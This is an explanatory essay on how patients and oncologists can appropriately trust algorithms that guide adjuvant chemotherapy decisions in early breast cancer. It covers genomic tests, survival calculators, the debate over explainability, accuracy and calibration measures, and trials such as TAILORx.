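# Trust in Algorithms That Guide Chemotherapy and Other Life-Changing Treatment

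## Chemotherapy decisions, algorithms and appropriate trust

After surgery for early breast cancer, a woman has to decide with her oncologist whether to have adjuvant chemotherapy, which is drug treatment that lowers the risk of the cancer returning. The drugs may kill remaining tumour cells that would otherwise have grown back years later. They may also do nothing for her, because the operation had already cured her or because the cancer will return despite them. They can also cause lasting harm. Algorithms now help with this decision, some by estimating her risk and others by recommending a treatment. What do she and her oncologist need to know about an algorithm before they rely on it? Does knowing it help them follow the algorithm when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?

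### The treatment decision

The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group (2023) estimated in *Anthracycline-containing and taxane-containing chemotherapy for early-stage operable breast cancer* that chemotherapy combining two families of drugs, anthracyclines and taxanes, reduces deaths from breast cancer by about 40% over the first decade after diagnosis. The proportion is similar whatever a woman's age or the size of her tumour, so how much she gains depends on her risk without chemotherapy. If 20 in 100 women like her would die of the cancer within ten years without it, a 40% reduction saves eight of them. If only three in 100 would die, it saves about one, and the other 99 go through the treatment with no gain in survival.

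Anthracyclines raise the long-term risk of heart disease and of acute myeloid leukaemia. The trials that the group pooled showed about one extra case of leukaemia for every 700 women treated. Taxanes can damage the peripheral nerves. Down To Earth's *Many women with breast cancer could avoid chemotherapy* also lists early menopause and possible infertility as risks. The trialists concluded that the benefit might be too small to outweigh the risks for women with low-risk tumours.

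Fear affects how patients weigh these figures. Andrews, Childers and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitators and barriers to reducing chemotherapy for early-stage breast cancer*, interviewed 24 patients with stage II or III disease and 16 patient advocates about joining a trial of reduced chemotherapy. Seventeen of the 40 were interested. Twenty-five mentioned fear that the cancer would return or that less treatment would not work, and some feared regret. One patient had seen research on the effects of less chemotherapy but chose the heavier course as a precaution, and said of her choice, "It was probably psychological." Others thought that good outcome data would make patients more willing to accept less. The sample is small and partly made up of advocates, so the counts are weak evidence about patients at large, but they suggest that patients weigh a low risk estimate against a strong wish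 to have done everything possible.

Oncologists learn slowly from experience, if at all, that they have misplaced their trust in a test, because they never see what the other choice would have brought. A woman who stays well after chemotherapy might have stayed well without it, and one whose cancer returns after she declines it might have relapsed anyway. University College London led the OPTIMA trial, whose results appeared in 2026 and covered women with a low score on Prosigna, a test of tumour genes. After five years, 93.7% of these women were alive and free of cancer without chemotherapy and 94.9% with it, according to *Landmark OPTIMA Trial Delivers Practice-Changing Evidence*, a release from Veracyte, which sells the test. An oncologist with 100 such patients would wait five years to see about 94 of them well without chemotherapy, or 95 with it, and would struggle to notice if the test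 performed somewhat worse than its maker claimed.

### Five kinds of algorithm

Oncologists use genomic scores, calculated from the activity of a set of tumour genes, to estimate the risk of recurrence. *The Use of Genomic Assays to Guide Chemotherapy in Breast Cancer* (Kalinsky, 2026) discusses the three best-known tests: Oncotype DX (21 genes), Prosigna (50 genes) and MammaPrint (70 genes). In the OPTIMA trial, a Prosigna score above 60 led to chemotherapy followed by hormone therapy, while a score of 60 or below led to hormone therapy alone.

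Survival calculators need no new laboratory work. A clinician enters the patient's age, the size and grade of the tumour, the number of affected lymph nodes and similar facts, and the calculator estimates her chance of surviving, say, ten years with and without each treatment.

Slide-reading models analyse a digital image of the stained tumour tissue that pathologists already examine. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one, ArteraAI Breast, which combines slide images with clinical facts to classify patients as at low or high risk of distant spread, according to HealthDay's *FDA Clears ArteraAI Breast for Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026). Agendia, the maker of MammaPrint, is training a model to estimate its own genomic test result from a slide. In LA Times' *Who Can Safely Skip Chemotherapy?* (2026), its chief medical officer said that the model was not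 yet as precise as the tissue test and that clinicians would not get it until it was. A similar tool, TumorSight Risk, which the FDA cleared in October 2026, analyses breast MRI scans instead of slides. OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) notes that clinicians should use its output alongside other clinical and pathological factors.

Treatment recommenders go further by naming or ranking treatments. Outside cancer care, Jacobs and colleagues held design sessions and interviews with clinicians about a tool for choosing antidepressants. One of their conclusions was that such a tool must handle information that conflicts with clinical guidelines.

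A chatbot is a language model that answers questions in ordinary prose. A patient can use one at home without a clinician present, and its answer may change depending on how she words her question.

These differences affect what it means to rely on each tool. With a genomic score, the oncologist and patient still have to get from the number to a decision, whereas a recommender does that for them. Much of the research on reliance has dealt with models that output a single label, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Reliance on such models is fairly easy to record, because a user either accepts the label or rejects it. It is harder to record with a chatbot, which may describe side effects correctly and make a wrong claim about benefit in the same paragraph.

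### From patient to developer

Patients seldom deal with the algorithm directly, except when they use chatbots. They trust their oncologist, whose trust in the algorithm depends on trust in the people who built and tested it.

In *Trust and shared decision‐making among individuals with multiple myeloma*, Whitney, White and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 people with this incurable blood cancer, and the interviews show how the first of these links forms. Part of the patients' trust came before any meeting, from the reputation of a hospital or specialist or from the word of friends and nurses. The rest grew as clinicians listened, returned calls, and explained why they preferred one regimen to another. One patient recalled trusting the clinicians at diagnosis "because I didn't have another choice". These are all grounds for trusting a person, and a patient can't use them to judge whether a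 score in her notes is accurate unless the clinician has looked into that for her.

Clinicians ask different questions. *Trust in Clinical AI* (2022), by Browne, Bakker and colleagues, reviews how trust develops as hospitals build and adopt these systems. In one study it describes, pathologists wanted to know how many cases, and of what kinds, the developers had used to train an algorithm, much as they would ask where a colleague had trained. They also wanted regulatory approval, published validation and the backing of respected medical leaders. The review predates the current generation of AI systems, but the questions still apply. Browne and colleagues argue that trust depends on the whole course of development and use, and that work on explanations alone misses most of this. However, some of the influences they describe, such as a respected local champion, a familiar brand and a good relationship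 with the development team, can raise trust in a poor algorithm about as much as in a good one.

The last link is hard for a clinician to inspect, because much of the available information comes from people with a stake in the product. Agendia issued the first results for its slide-reading model in a company release and a congress talk. UBC News' *Genomic test co-invented by UBC researchers* (2026) announced the success of a test that a UBC professor had helped to invent. Krzysztof Geras, who led the work on another slide-reading model and co-founded a company that develops AI for cancer care, told Technology Networks' *AI Test Predicts Recurrence of Breast Cancer* that the model had matched or outperformed a widely used genomic test. A figure from an interested source can still be correct, but when an oncologist repeats it to a patient, the patient's trust in the oncologist makes it more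 credible.

### What trust and reliance mean

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will serve their goals when they are uncertain and could be harmed. Browne and colleagues take this definition from the automation researchers Lee and See, and stress that trust cannot simply be inferred from behaviour. Reliance is what a person does with a recommendation, whether they follow it, adjust towards it or set it aside. Browne and colleagues use "reliance" for asking a system's advice and "compliance" for following it, but the usage in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), where reliance means acting on advice, is more convenient. Trust and reliance do not always match. An oncologist may seriously doubt a score but follow it because a guideline or an insurer calls for it. Another may think highly of the same score but set it aside for a patient who dreads recurrence more than side effects.

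Appropriate reliance means following a recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a two-part definition that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Over-reliance is following wrong recommendations, which researchers call automation bias when people defer without checking. Under-reliance is rejecting correct recommendations, which is called algorithm aversion when people reject them because they came from a machine.

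Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how well the system performs. It differs from risk calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. Good trust calibration does not ensure appropriate reliance, because an oncologist may know that an algorithm is right in 80 cases out of 100 without knowing which 20 it gets wrong.

### A hundred cases

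An invented example shows exactly how more trust differs from better trust. For each of 100 patients, either chemotherapy or no chemotherapy is the right choice. The doctor makes a provisional choice and then sees the algorithm's recommendation. The doctor and the algorithm are both right in 60 cases, only the doctor is right in 10, only the algorithm is right in 20, and neither is right in 10.

The doctor and the algorithm agree in 70 of these cases (60 where both are right and 10 where both are wrong), so the recommendation changes nothing there. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of reliance, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* also argues. For the same reason, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how often people accept advice using only the cases where it contradicts their first decision. In this example, the algorithm's effect depends on what the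 doctor does in the other 30 cases.

| What the doctor does | Right advice rejected (of 20) | Own right choice abandoned (of 10) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the algorithm | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Always follows it | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Follows it in 15 of the 20 and in 5 of the 10 | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| Selects perfectly | 0 | 0 | 90 |

If the doctor follows the algorithm in a share *f* of the 20 cases where it alone is right, and in a share *g* of the 10 where the doctor alone is right, the number of right decisions is 60 + 20*f* + 10(1 − *g*). A doctor who cannot tell the two groups apart follows the algorithm equally often in both, so *f* equals *g* and the total is 70 + 10*f*. More trust then produces more right decisions, but only because this algorithm is right more often than this doctor. If the 10 and the 20 were swapped, as might happen when a hospital applies the algorithm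 to patients unlike those in its training data, the total would be 80 − 10*f*. More trust would then produce fewer right decisions, even though the doctor's attitude and conduct had not changed.

The selective doctor in the third row shows some judgement, since she accepts good advice more often than bad. Yet she does no better than the doctor who always obeys the algorithm, because the algorithm was right in five of the ten cases where she overruled it. Overruling improves her results only if she is right more than half the times she does it. The two doctors also harm different patients. The obedient one harms ten people whom her own judgement would have served. The selective one harms five of those and another five whom the algorithm would have served. A simple count also treats a missed cure and a needless course of chemotherapy as equal errors, which few patients would accept.

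In real studies, people's judgement can be worse than this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting AI advice that was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so they handled the advice appropriately in 63.9%. Always following the AI would have scored 75%. With one version of the interface, people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode incorrect advice 43.8% of the time. With another, the rates were 77.4% and 35.4%. Appropriate reliance was higher with the second version, at about 67% of trials compared with about 62%, but this total alone doesn't show that participants were only more willing to follow the AI and no better at telling good advice from bad.

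The arithmetic also shows the difference between two kinds of information that people often confuse. Accuracy disclosure covers how developers trained and tested a system and how often it is right. A doctor who learns from it that the algorithm is right more often than she is, on average, can go from 70 right decisions to 80. To get from 80 towards 90, she needs information that distinguishes one patient from another. An explanation of why the system gave this output for this patient might provide that information, or it might only make the output more persuasive.

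### Which evidence can answer which question

The example assumes that somebody knows the right answer in every case, but nobody does for adjuvant chemotherapy. Each kind of evidence deals with this problem differently. Philosophical and legal argument can establish what would justify trust in an algorithm and whether justified trust requires an explanation, but not how people will behave. Randomised trials compare groups of patients, so they can show whether women whose treatment follows a score fare as well as others, even though nobody can observe how any one woman would have fared with different treatment. Validation studies compare predictions with what later happened to patients. They can test discrimination (how well a model ranks patients by risk) and risk calibration, but not how doctors respond to the result.

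In experiments on decision-making, researchers use cases for which they already have an answer or a reference standard. This lets them count instances of over-reliance and under-reliance, but the setting is less like a real consultation. Studies of systems in use have the real setting but usually lack a known answer. Surveys, interviews and citizens' juries record what people want and what they believe would earn their trust. When people ask for explanations, that is good evidence that they want them, but not that explanations improve decisions. Labels, laws and public documents establish what developers must disclose and what information a patient or clinician could find before relying on an algorithm, whether or not anyone reads it.

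## Arguments about what would justify trust

Philosophers, doctors and statisticians disagree about what would justify trust in a medical algorithm. Some hold that a good enough track record justifies it, while others want reasons for each output. Some object that trust is the wrong attitude to take toward a machine, and others worry more about the goals its designers gave it than about whether it is right.

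A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see. A 68-year-old woman has had a breast tumour removed, and an algorithm recommends adjuvant chemotherapy because it would raise her chance of being alive in ten years by two percentage points. If chemotherapy cuts breast cancer deaths by about 40%, as the trialists estimated, that gain means about five in 100 women like her would die of the cancer without it and three with it. But she most fears permanent nerve damage, which taxanes can cause.

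### Reliability without a known mechanism

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has never required an explanation before using something that works. He drew on cases like aspirin, which doctors prescribed long before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium, whose effect on mood is still not fully understood. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the question and treat London as the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first. London claims that medical knowledge of causes is so patchy that tested results are often more dependable than the theories meant to explain them. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent breast cancer from recurring, until clinical trials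 showed the theory to be false. On this view, an algorithm that nobody can follow is no more unusual than much of ordinary medical practice, and choosing less accurate models because they are easier to understand puts patients at risk.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, supply a theory of knowledge to go with this. They call it computational reliabilism: a person is justified in believing an output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary system, "dose-AI", that calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. Hospital staff need not follow its calculations. They need evidence of its reliability, which can come from four places:

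- comparison of its results with known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result is an artefact of the model
- its history of success and failure in use
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma argue that an algorithm's reliability justifies believing its output but is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly warns that a premature baby is at raised risk of a serious infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, another waits for symptoms because of the side effects, and both can say that they put safety first. Similarly, a good record could justify the 68-year-old's oncologist in believing the two-point estimate, but not in concluding that the patient should have the drugs.

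In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) identify a weakness in the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data, and the world they describe changes too. The paper's example is an algorithm that has correctly learned to link living near a toxic factory with severe cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm may keep pushing some people in the area towards surgery they do not need. Nobody notices, because a patient who has an unnecessary operation and stays well looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment.

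If the algorithm overstated the 68-year-old's risk, she would have chemotherapy, stay well and add one more case to its history of successful use. Durán and Jongsma rely on that history as one of their four kinds of evidence, but in this case it would be misleading.

In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say that their list of indicators can be extended and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. They had already noted that Watson for Oncology, IBM's treatment recommender, was not equally reliable in New York and in Copenhagen. Blackman and Veerapen add that failures of this kind come from the training data and how developers built the system. A developer can disclose both without explaining any single output, and a clinician can then check whether the patient resembles the people in the data. This is a good reply, but the reliability argument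 now requires more than it first seemed to. The evidence must be recent and come from patients like the one being treated, and some of it must come from trials that could detect overtreatment.

Another objection, made by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, is that a less accurate system may do patients more good if clinicians can interpret it. Suppose a doctor always follows an opaque algorithm because she can't tell its good advice from its bad. If the algorithm is right in 80 cases out of 100, so is she. With a simpler model that is right in only 78, she would get 83 right if she could follow its reasoning well enough to correct five of its 22 errors without wrongly overruling it elsewhere. The example shows only that this result is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether real clinicians catch errors this way.

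### What an explanation would have to do

People who want to require explanations expect them to help clinicians catch errors, allow patients to give informed consent, and make it possible to hold someone accountable for the decision afterwards. The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks explainability is important enough to be a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. Blackman and Veerapen found no agreement in the 34 papers, and no movement towards it over the six years the papers spanned.

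One author they quote answers the lithium comparison by arguing that a doctor who prescribes lithium does not know how it works, but does know which facts about the patient led to the prescription. She can hold back if, for example, the patient is much older than anyone in the trials. When an opaque algorithm recommends a treatment, she does not know which facts led to the recommendation.

To explain an opaque algorithm, developers usually apply a second method to the finished model to estimate which inputs mattered. They may show the result as a heat map over a tumour slide, for example. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that failures of these techniques can mislead people making decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, on both the developers'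 own data and data from elsewhere, and advise against making explanation a condition of clinical use.

Using a second model to explain a black box raises a logical problem as well as a practical one. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who include Ghassemi, argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if the second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box. The second must therefore differ from the first, or at least nobody can know that it doesn't. Durán and Jongsma similarly question what reason anyone has to believe the explaining model, since its own workings may be just as obscure. But they weaken their case by also calling transparency necessary for establishing reliability, an inconsistency that Véliz and colleagues noticed. In a later response, Durán and Jongsma instead present reliability as an alternative to transparency.

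The dilemma shows that an after-the-fact explanation cannot guarantee that the algorithm is right about the 68-year-old, but not that such an explanation is useless. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that these explanations only approximate the model but argues that they can still improve users' practical grasp of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also defend the field against doubts about the reliability of its methods. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, warn instead of "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. The two sides make opposite predictions about how clinicians behave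 when they see an explanation, and experiments can test these predictions.

A designer might avoid the dilemma by building a model that people can read from the start. London assumes that such models are usually less accurate. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, cite recent work in which readable models performed as well as the best opaque ones. In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2018) built several models on 70% of the records of 1,309 people on the Titanic and tested them on the rest. A short decision tree, which asks a few questions about title, class and family size, predicted who survived with 80.6% accuracy, against 79.4% for a neural network. The gap is too small to mean much, and resampling the test data gave the tree only a 63% chance of being the best of the models. Passenger records are also much simpler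 than a digital image of a tumour. But the example shows that readable models are not always less accurate, and anyone who claims that one would be less accurate than a particular cancer algorithm should have tried the simpler model.

Consent and accountability raise different issues from error. Blackman and Veerapen describe a dispute over whether consent requires a patient to understand how a result was produced or only what benefits and harms to expect. They compare an unexplained output with a diagnosis of a condition that has no known cause. On accountability, Durán and Jongsma observe that doctors remain responsible when they use MRI scanners, even though they could not fully explain how the scanners work. In a reply to critics, they say a doctor should at least understand the input data and its quality and be able to judge whether the output is reasonable.

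Suppose an explanation shows that the number of affected lymph nodes raised the 68-year-old's estimated risk more than any other factor. If someone entered that number wrongly, the oncologist might spot the error. But the patient would learn nothing about nerve damage from the explanation. It would help her more to know that the algorithm takes only survival into account, which the developer could tell every patient in one sentence without explaining how the algorithm works internally.

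### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) contrasts two men who each rely on someone to act in a certain way. One is a thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and counts on her to do it again next week. The other has chronic pain and returns to the doctor who has supported him for 15 years. It would be odd to say that the thief trusts the homeowner, which raises the question of what the patient's attitude has that the thief's lacks.

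Hatherley draws on two accounts of trust from earlier philosophers. In the first, to trust a doctor is to believe that she will act for the patient's good because it is his good, or because she is moved by the thought that he is counting on her. In the second, trust involves a judgement about what the doctor ought to do, and if she accepts that trust, she takes on a duty and deserves blame for neglecting it. An algorithm has no motives, and it would make no sense to blame one for a fatal misdiagnosis. People would instead blame its designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician. Hatherley concludes that people can rely on an algorithm, as they rely on the sun to rise, but cannot trust it.

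He does not think this matters much while algorithms remain tools like the stethoscope, because patients then still trust the doctor who interprets the result. He worries about algorithms that outperform doctors. He argues that a doctor who knows of a more accurate source ought to defer to it, and that as she does so, her patients will come to depend on something that cannot care about them.

This dispute is partly about what "trust" means. Lee and See define it in terms of whether a system will serve a person's goals, which doesn't require goodwill. Someone who uses the word that way can agree with everything Hatherley says about motives and still speak of trust in algorithms. Afroogh and colleagues instead define trust as confidence that comes from understanding or familiarity, and reliance as dependence on performance that people can verify. No experiment could show which usage is correct.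 Hatherley also sets aside trust in institutions, a significant omission because a hospital or a manufacturer does have obligations and can take the blame for a bad algorithm.

Yet the distinction holds whatever words are used for it, because a person can give a patient something that an algorithm cannot. Mattioli and Pelillo use a classification from Stephen Holland and David Stocks, in which everyday reliance is the expectation of competence, "specific trust" is the belief that a doctor will consider this patient's own needs when the right treatment is uncertain, and "general trust" is an unconditional sense of safety. The 68-year-old can rely on a well-tested algorithm for her survival estimate, but she needs specific trust in her oncologist, who can learn that she dreads nerve damage and take that into account.

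Her case also shows where Hatherley's argument about deference goes too far. If a calculator predicts survival better than the oncologist, the oncologist should defer to it about survival. But that accuracy is no reason to defer to it on whether two extra survivors in 100 are worth the risk to her hands and feet. The loss of trust that Hatherley fears would follow if doctors let the survival prediction settle whether the treatment is worth that risk. Researchers could observe whether doctors do this and whether patients then feel less cared for.

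### Treatments ranked by survival

Rosalind McDougall warned in 2019 that algorithms might settle what treatment should aim for without anyone noticing. In Durán and Jongsma's restatement of the objection, a system that ranks treatments by how far they lengthen life could bring back paternalism, in which the expert decides what is good for the patient. A patient who would rather minimise suffering might never get to choose on that basis.

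A ranking by survival alone puts chemotherapy first for every woman who stands to gain anything from it, whether the gain is ten percentage points or a tenth of one. To see what this leaves out, let *p* be the extra chance of permanent nerve damage from the drugs. Let *w* be how bad the patient thinks that damage would be, on a scale where 0 is no harm at all and 1 is as bad as dying within ten years. Ignoring other side effects, chemotherapy is the better choice for the 68-year-old only if

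0.02 > *p* × *w*.

Suppose *p* is 10%. Chemotherapy then suits a woman only if she puts *w* below 0.2. If two women have the same tumour and the same perfectly accurate estimate, but one puts *w* at 0.1 and the other at 0.3, the first should accept the drugs and the second should refuse them. Ranking treatments by survival in effect sets *w* at zero for everyone.

Véliz and colleagues think that opacity makes this worse. If an opaque algorithm recommends a course of chemotherapy, patient and doctor can do little to find out its assumptions about the value of a longer life or the tolerance of pain. Durán and Jongsma answer that the problem is the lack of choice, not the opacity. They are partly right, because a fully transparent ranking by survival would serve the 68-year-old no better. But transparency would at least let her see which value was left out of the ranking.

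One proposal is to offer several suitable treatments in ranked order, with information about risks and side effects, and have the doctor discuss them with the patient. The ranking is the weak part, since any ranking needs a criterion. A simpler approach is to show the patient the outcomes, such as how many more women are alive at ten years and how many more have lasting nerve damage, and let her rank the treatments herself.

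Showing patients the predicted outcomes is not neutral either, because someone has to choose which outcomes to include. A display that shows survival but omits side effects still favours treatment. However, patients can ask about a missing outcome more easily than about a weight hidden in a formula. Some patients will see the figures and ask what the doctor would do, and she can answer if she has first found out what the patient cares about.

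### Claims about an algorithm and claims by it

Spiegelhalter (2020), in *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, distinguishes claims made about an algorithm, such as a company's statement that its test is accurate, from claims made by it, such as the two-point gain on the 68-year-old's screen. The dispute between reliability and explanation tends to confuse the two. Either can be sound when the other is not. An algorithm may truthfully be reported to perform well on average and still give a bad estimate for a woman unlike those in the data, and a calculator may give sound estimates even if the company selling it exaggerates its accuracy.

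In his 2018 lecture, Spiegelhalter adopted the philosopher Onora O'Neill's advice that organisations should stop trying to increase trust and instead try to demonstrate trustworthiness. Disclosing information is not enough unless people can find it, understand it, use it and check it. A press release with a single accuracy figure is easy to find and understand but gives readers almost no way to check the figure.

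For the evidence itself he proposes four phases, modelled on those for new drugs. The right-hand column applies them to the invented patient.

| Phase | Testing an algorithm | What it could tell the 68-year-old and her oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance on stored cases | Whether predicted deaths match actual deaths among women like her |
| 2 | Comparison with human judgement, and tests with users | Whether oncologists read the estimate correctly |
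| 3 | Controlled trials of its impact | Whether patients do better when their doctors use it |
| 4 | Monitoring in routine use | Whether the estimate still holds as patients and treatments change |

Spiegelhalter's best example of why testing should not stop at the first phase, even if the results are good, is a trial published in 1992 of a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. Over 29 months, 40 junior doctors saw more than 5,000 patients. Some doctors worked as usual, some filled in a form that asked for an initial diagnosis, and others had the form and the computer, in some cases with feedback on their performance. The program was clumsy and only 64% accurate. When it diagnosed appendicitis it was wrong more than half the time, and it very rarely corrected a doctor's mistake. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, admissions and operations fell by more than 45%. Spiegelhalter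 attributes this to the forms and the computer together, which encouraged junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis, so the program helped for reasons that had little to do with its advice. The case supports the objection that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard raise against London, since accuracy was a poor guide to what happened to patients, though here patients did better than the program's accuracy suggested.

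Spiegelhalter also describes Predict, a survival calculator for use after breast cancer surgery. He worked with its developers. In 2018, it was based on an analysis of 3,700 women, and researchers had validated it on three independent datasets. It estimated survival for up to 15 years with each possible adjuvant treatment and allowed for the chance that a patient would die of something else first, which matters more at 68 than at 40. Doctors and patients used the same screen, and Predict had about 30,000 users a month.

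Predict explains its estimates in five successive layers: a short verbal summary, graphs and numbers, text and tables about the method, the mathematics, and the code. A user can also change an input and immediately see how the estimate changes. This gives supporters of explanation some of what they want and avoids the dilemma about second models, because the user is testing Predict itself. The 68-year-old might read the summary while a hospital statistician checks the equations for her.

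The calculator also shows survival with and without chemotherapy instead of ranking the two, so it leaves the decision to her. It had less to offer on side effects, the outcome she fears most, because in 2018 the team was only starting a trial of adding that information. Comparing Predict's predictions with what happened can show whether women survive as often as predicted, but not how much the drugs contributed to any woman's survival. Spiegelhalter's slides accordingly describe the treatment effects as "assumed", and the evidence for them has to come from randomised trials.

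Users can find a gap like the one about side effects without understanding the mathematics. Spiegelhalter's group also adapted a model that tells people the "age" of their heart, and 2.9 million people used it in three days. Many were annoyed that it ignored exercise. It did so because the family doctors' records behind it did not include physical fitness. The group decided to add fitness to the model.

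### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Researchers can test whether an algorithm performs as well in a second hospital, whether an interpretable model of tumour slides performs as well as an opaque one, and whether explanations help doctors catch errors. In 2021 Durán and Jongsma conceded to their critics that evidence on how black-box algorithms fit into clinical work was still scarce.

Experiments can test only some of the reasons people give for wanting an algorithm's output explained. If they showed that explanations never improved a decision, the argument that explanations help people catch errors would fail. A patient could still hold that respect requires giving her a reason when a machine's output shapes her treatment. Experiments could measure how much accuracy is lost by using a model that people can understand, but they could not settle how much is worth giving up.

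Better studies could also narrow the range around the 68-year-old's two-point gain and give her a firm figure for the chance of nerve damage. But another woman with the same figures might choose differently without either of them making a mistake.

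## Trials and validation studies of the algorithms

The 68-year-old's two-percentage-point gain is her risk of dying of the cancer without chemotherapy (5%) multiplied by the share of that risk that the drugs remove (40%). An algorithm usually estimates the risk, and trials of the drugs provide the share. If either number is wrong, the gain will be wrong too, and a developer's published accuracy figure may not reveal the error.

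### What an accuracy figure means for one patient

The simplest measure of accuracy is the percentage of patients for whom a model was right, which depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In the OPTIMA trial, about 94% of patients with a low Prosigna score were alive and free of breast cancer after five years on hormone therapy alone. Predicting this outcome for all of them would have been right about 94% of the time, even with no information about individual patients.

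Researchers tend to report discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients from lower to higher risk. They usually measure it with the area under the curve (AUC). For cancer recurrence, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient whose cancer returned than to a randomly chosen patient whose cancer did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

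Suppose a model gives four women recurrence risks of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and the cancer returns in the women at 30% and 10%. There are four ways to pair a woman who relapsed with one who did not. The model gives the higher risk to the woman who relapsed in every pair except the one at 10% and 20%, so its AUC is 0.75. Halving all four risks would not change their order, so the AUC would stay the same.

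Risk calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed rates. To check it, researchers group patients with similar predictions and count how many relapse. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 women a 20% risk of relapse, about 20 of them will relapse, though nobody can tell beforehand which ones. The check is harder when the model predicts risk without chemotherapy, because most women at high risk have chemotherapy. If the drugs work, fewer of these women relapse than the model predicted, so a well-calibrated model appears to overestimate risk.

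A patient deciding about chemotherapy needs the size of the risk, because her likely gain depends on it:

gain = risk without chemotherapy × relative reduction from chemotherapy.

If a woman's risk of recurrence is 20% and chemotherapy lowers it by 30%, her risk falls by 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or six percentage points. About 17 women like her (1 ÷ 0.06) would need chemotherapy for one of them to avoid a recurrence. The table compares this with the result from a model that halves everyone's estimated risk.

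| | Well-calibrated model | Model that halves every risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without chemotherapy | 20% | 10% |
| Risk with chemotherapy | 14% | 7% |
| Gain | 6 points | 3 points |
| Women treated for one to benefit | 17 | 33 |
| AUC | the same | the same |

A woman who would accept the drugs only for a gain of at least five points would have chemotherapy if her oncologist used the well-calibrated model and decline it if her oncologist used the other. Neither of them could tell from the AUC which model was well calibrated.

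The relative reduction is uncertain too. *21-Gene Recurrence Score and Adjuvant Chemotherapy Decision for Breast Cancer Patients* puts the reduction in breast cancer deaths from standard adjuvant chemotherapy at one third, while the trialists put it at 40% for combinations of anthracyclines and taxanes. A woman with a 20% risk of dying of the cancer would gain about seven percentage points by the first figure and eight by the second. Both figures are averages over many tumours, and she would gain nothing, however high her risk, if chemotherapy has no effect on her kind of tumour.

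A model can have good discrimination and good risk calibration and still be only prognostic, meaning that it estimates how the disease is likely to progress. A predictive model estimates whether a given treatment will change that course. To show that a model is predictive, researchers have to compare treated and untreated patients at different levels of the score. *The Prognostic and Predictive Value of Genomic Assays* describes such a comparison, which used tumour samples from an older trial, NSABP B-20. Chemotherapy cut the rate of distant recurrence at ten years by 27.6 percentage points among women with an Oncotype DX score of 31 or more, but changed it by about one point among women with scores below 18.

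Higher risk explains some of this contrast, since a fixed relative reduction spares more women where more would relapse, but it cannot explain all of it. If chemotherapy cut the risk of distant relapse by 30%, a gain of 27.6 points would mean that 92% of the high-scoring women would have had a distant relapse without it, which is implausible for cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes. The drugs must have removed a larger share of the risk in high-scoring tumours, which makes the score predictive as well as prognostic, at least for the older drugs used in that trial.

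### TAILORx

Doctors give chemotherapy mostly to women who they think need it, so in ordinary records the women who had it often fare worse than those who did not. Random assignment removes this distortion. *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer* (Sparano, Gray and colleagues, 2018) reported the results of TAILORx, a trial that used Oncotype DX to decide who would be randomised. Between 2006 and 2010 the trial enrolled 10,273 women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Their tumours were of the most common type, which grows in response to hormones and does not overproduce the protein HER2.

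Oncotype DX gives a recurrence score from 0 to 100. Women with a score of 10 or less had hormone therapy alone, and those with a score of 26 or more were assigned chemotherapy as well. The trial randomly assigned only the 6,711 women with scores from 11 to 25 to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy. The main measure was invasive disease-free survival, the share of women who were alive with no invasive recurrence and no new cancer. After nine years it was 83.3% with hormone therapy alone and 84.3% with chemotherapy added. The share free of distant recurrence was 94.5% without chemotherapy and 95.0% with it, and overall survival was 93.9% without chemotherapy and 93.8% with it.

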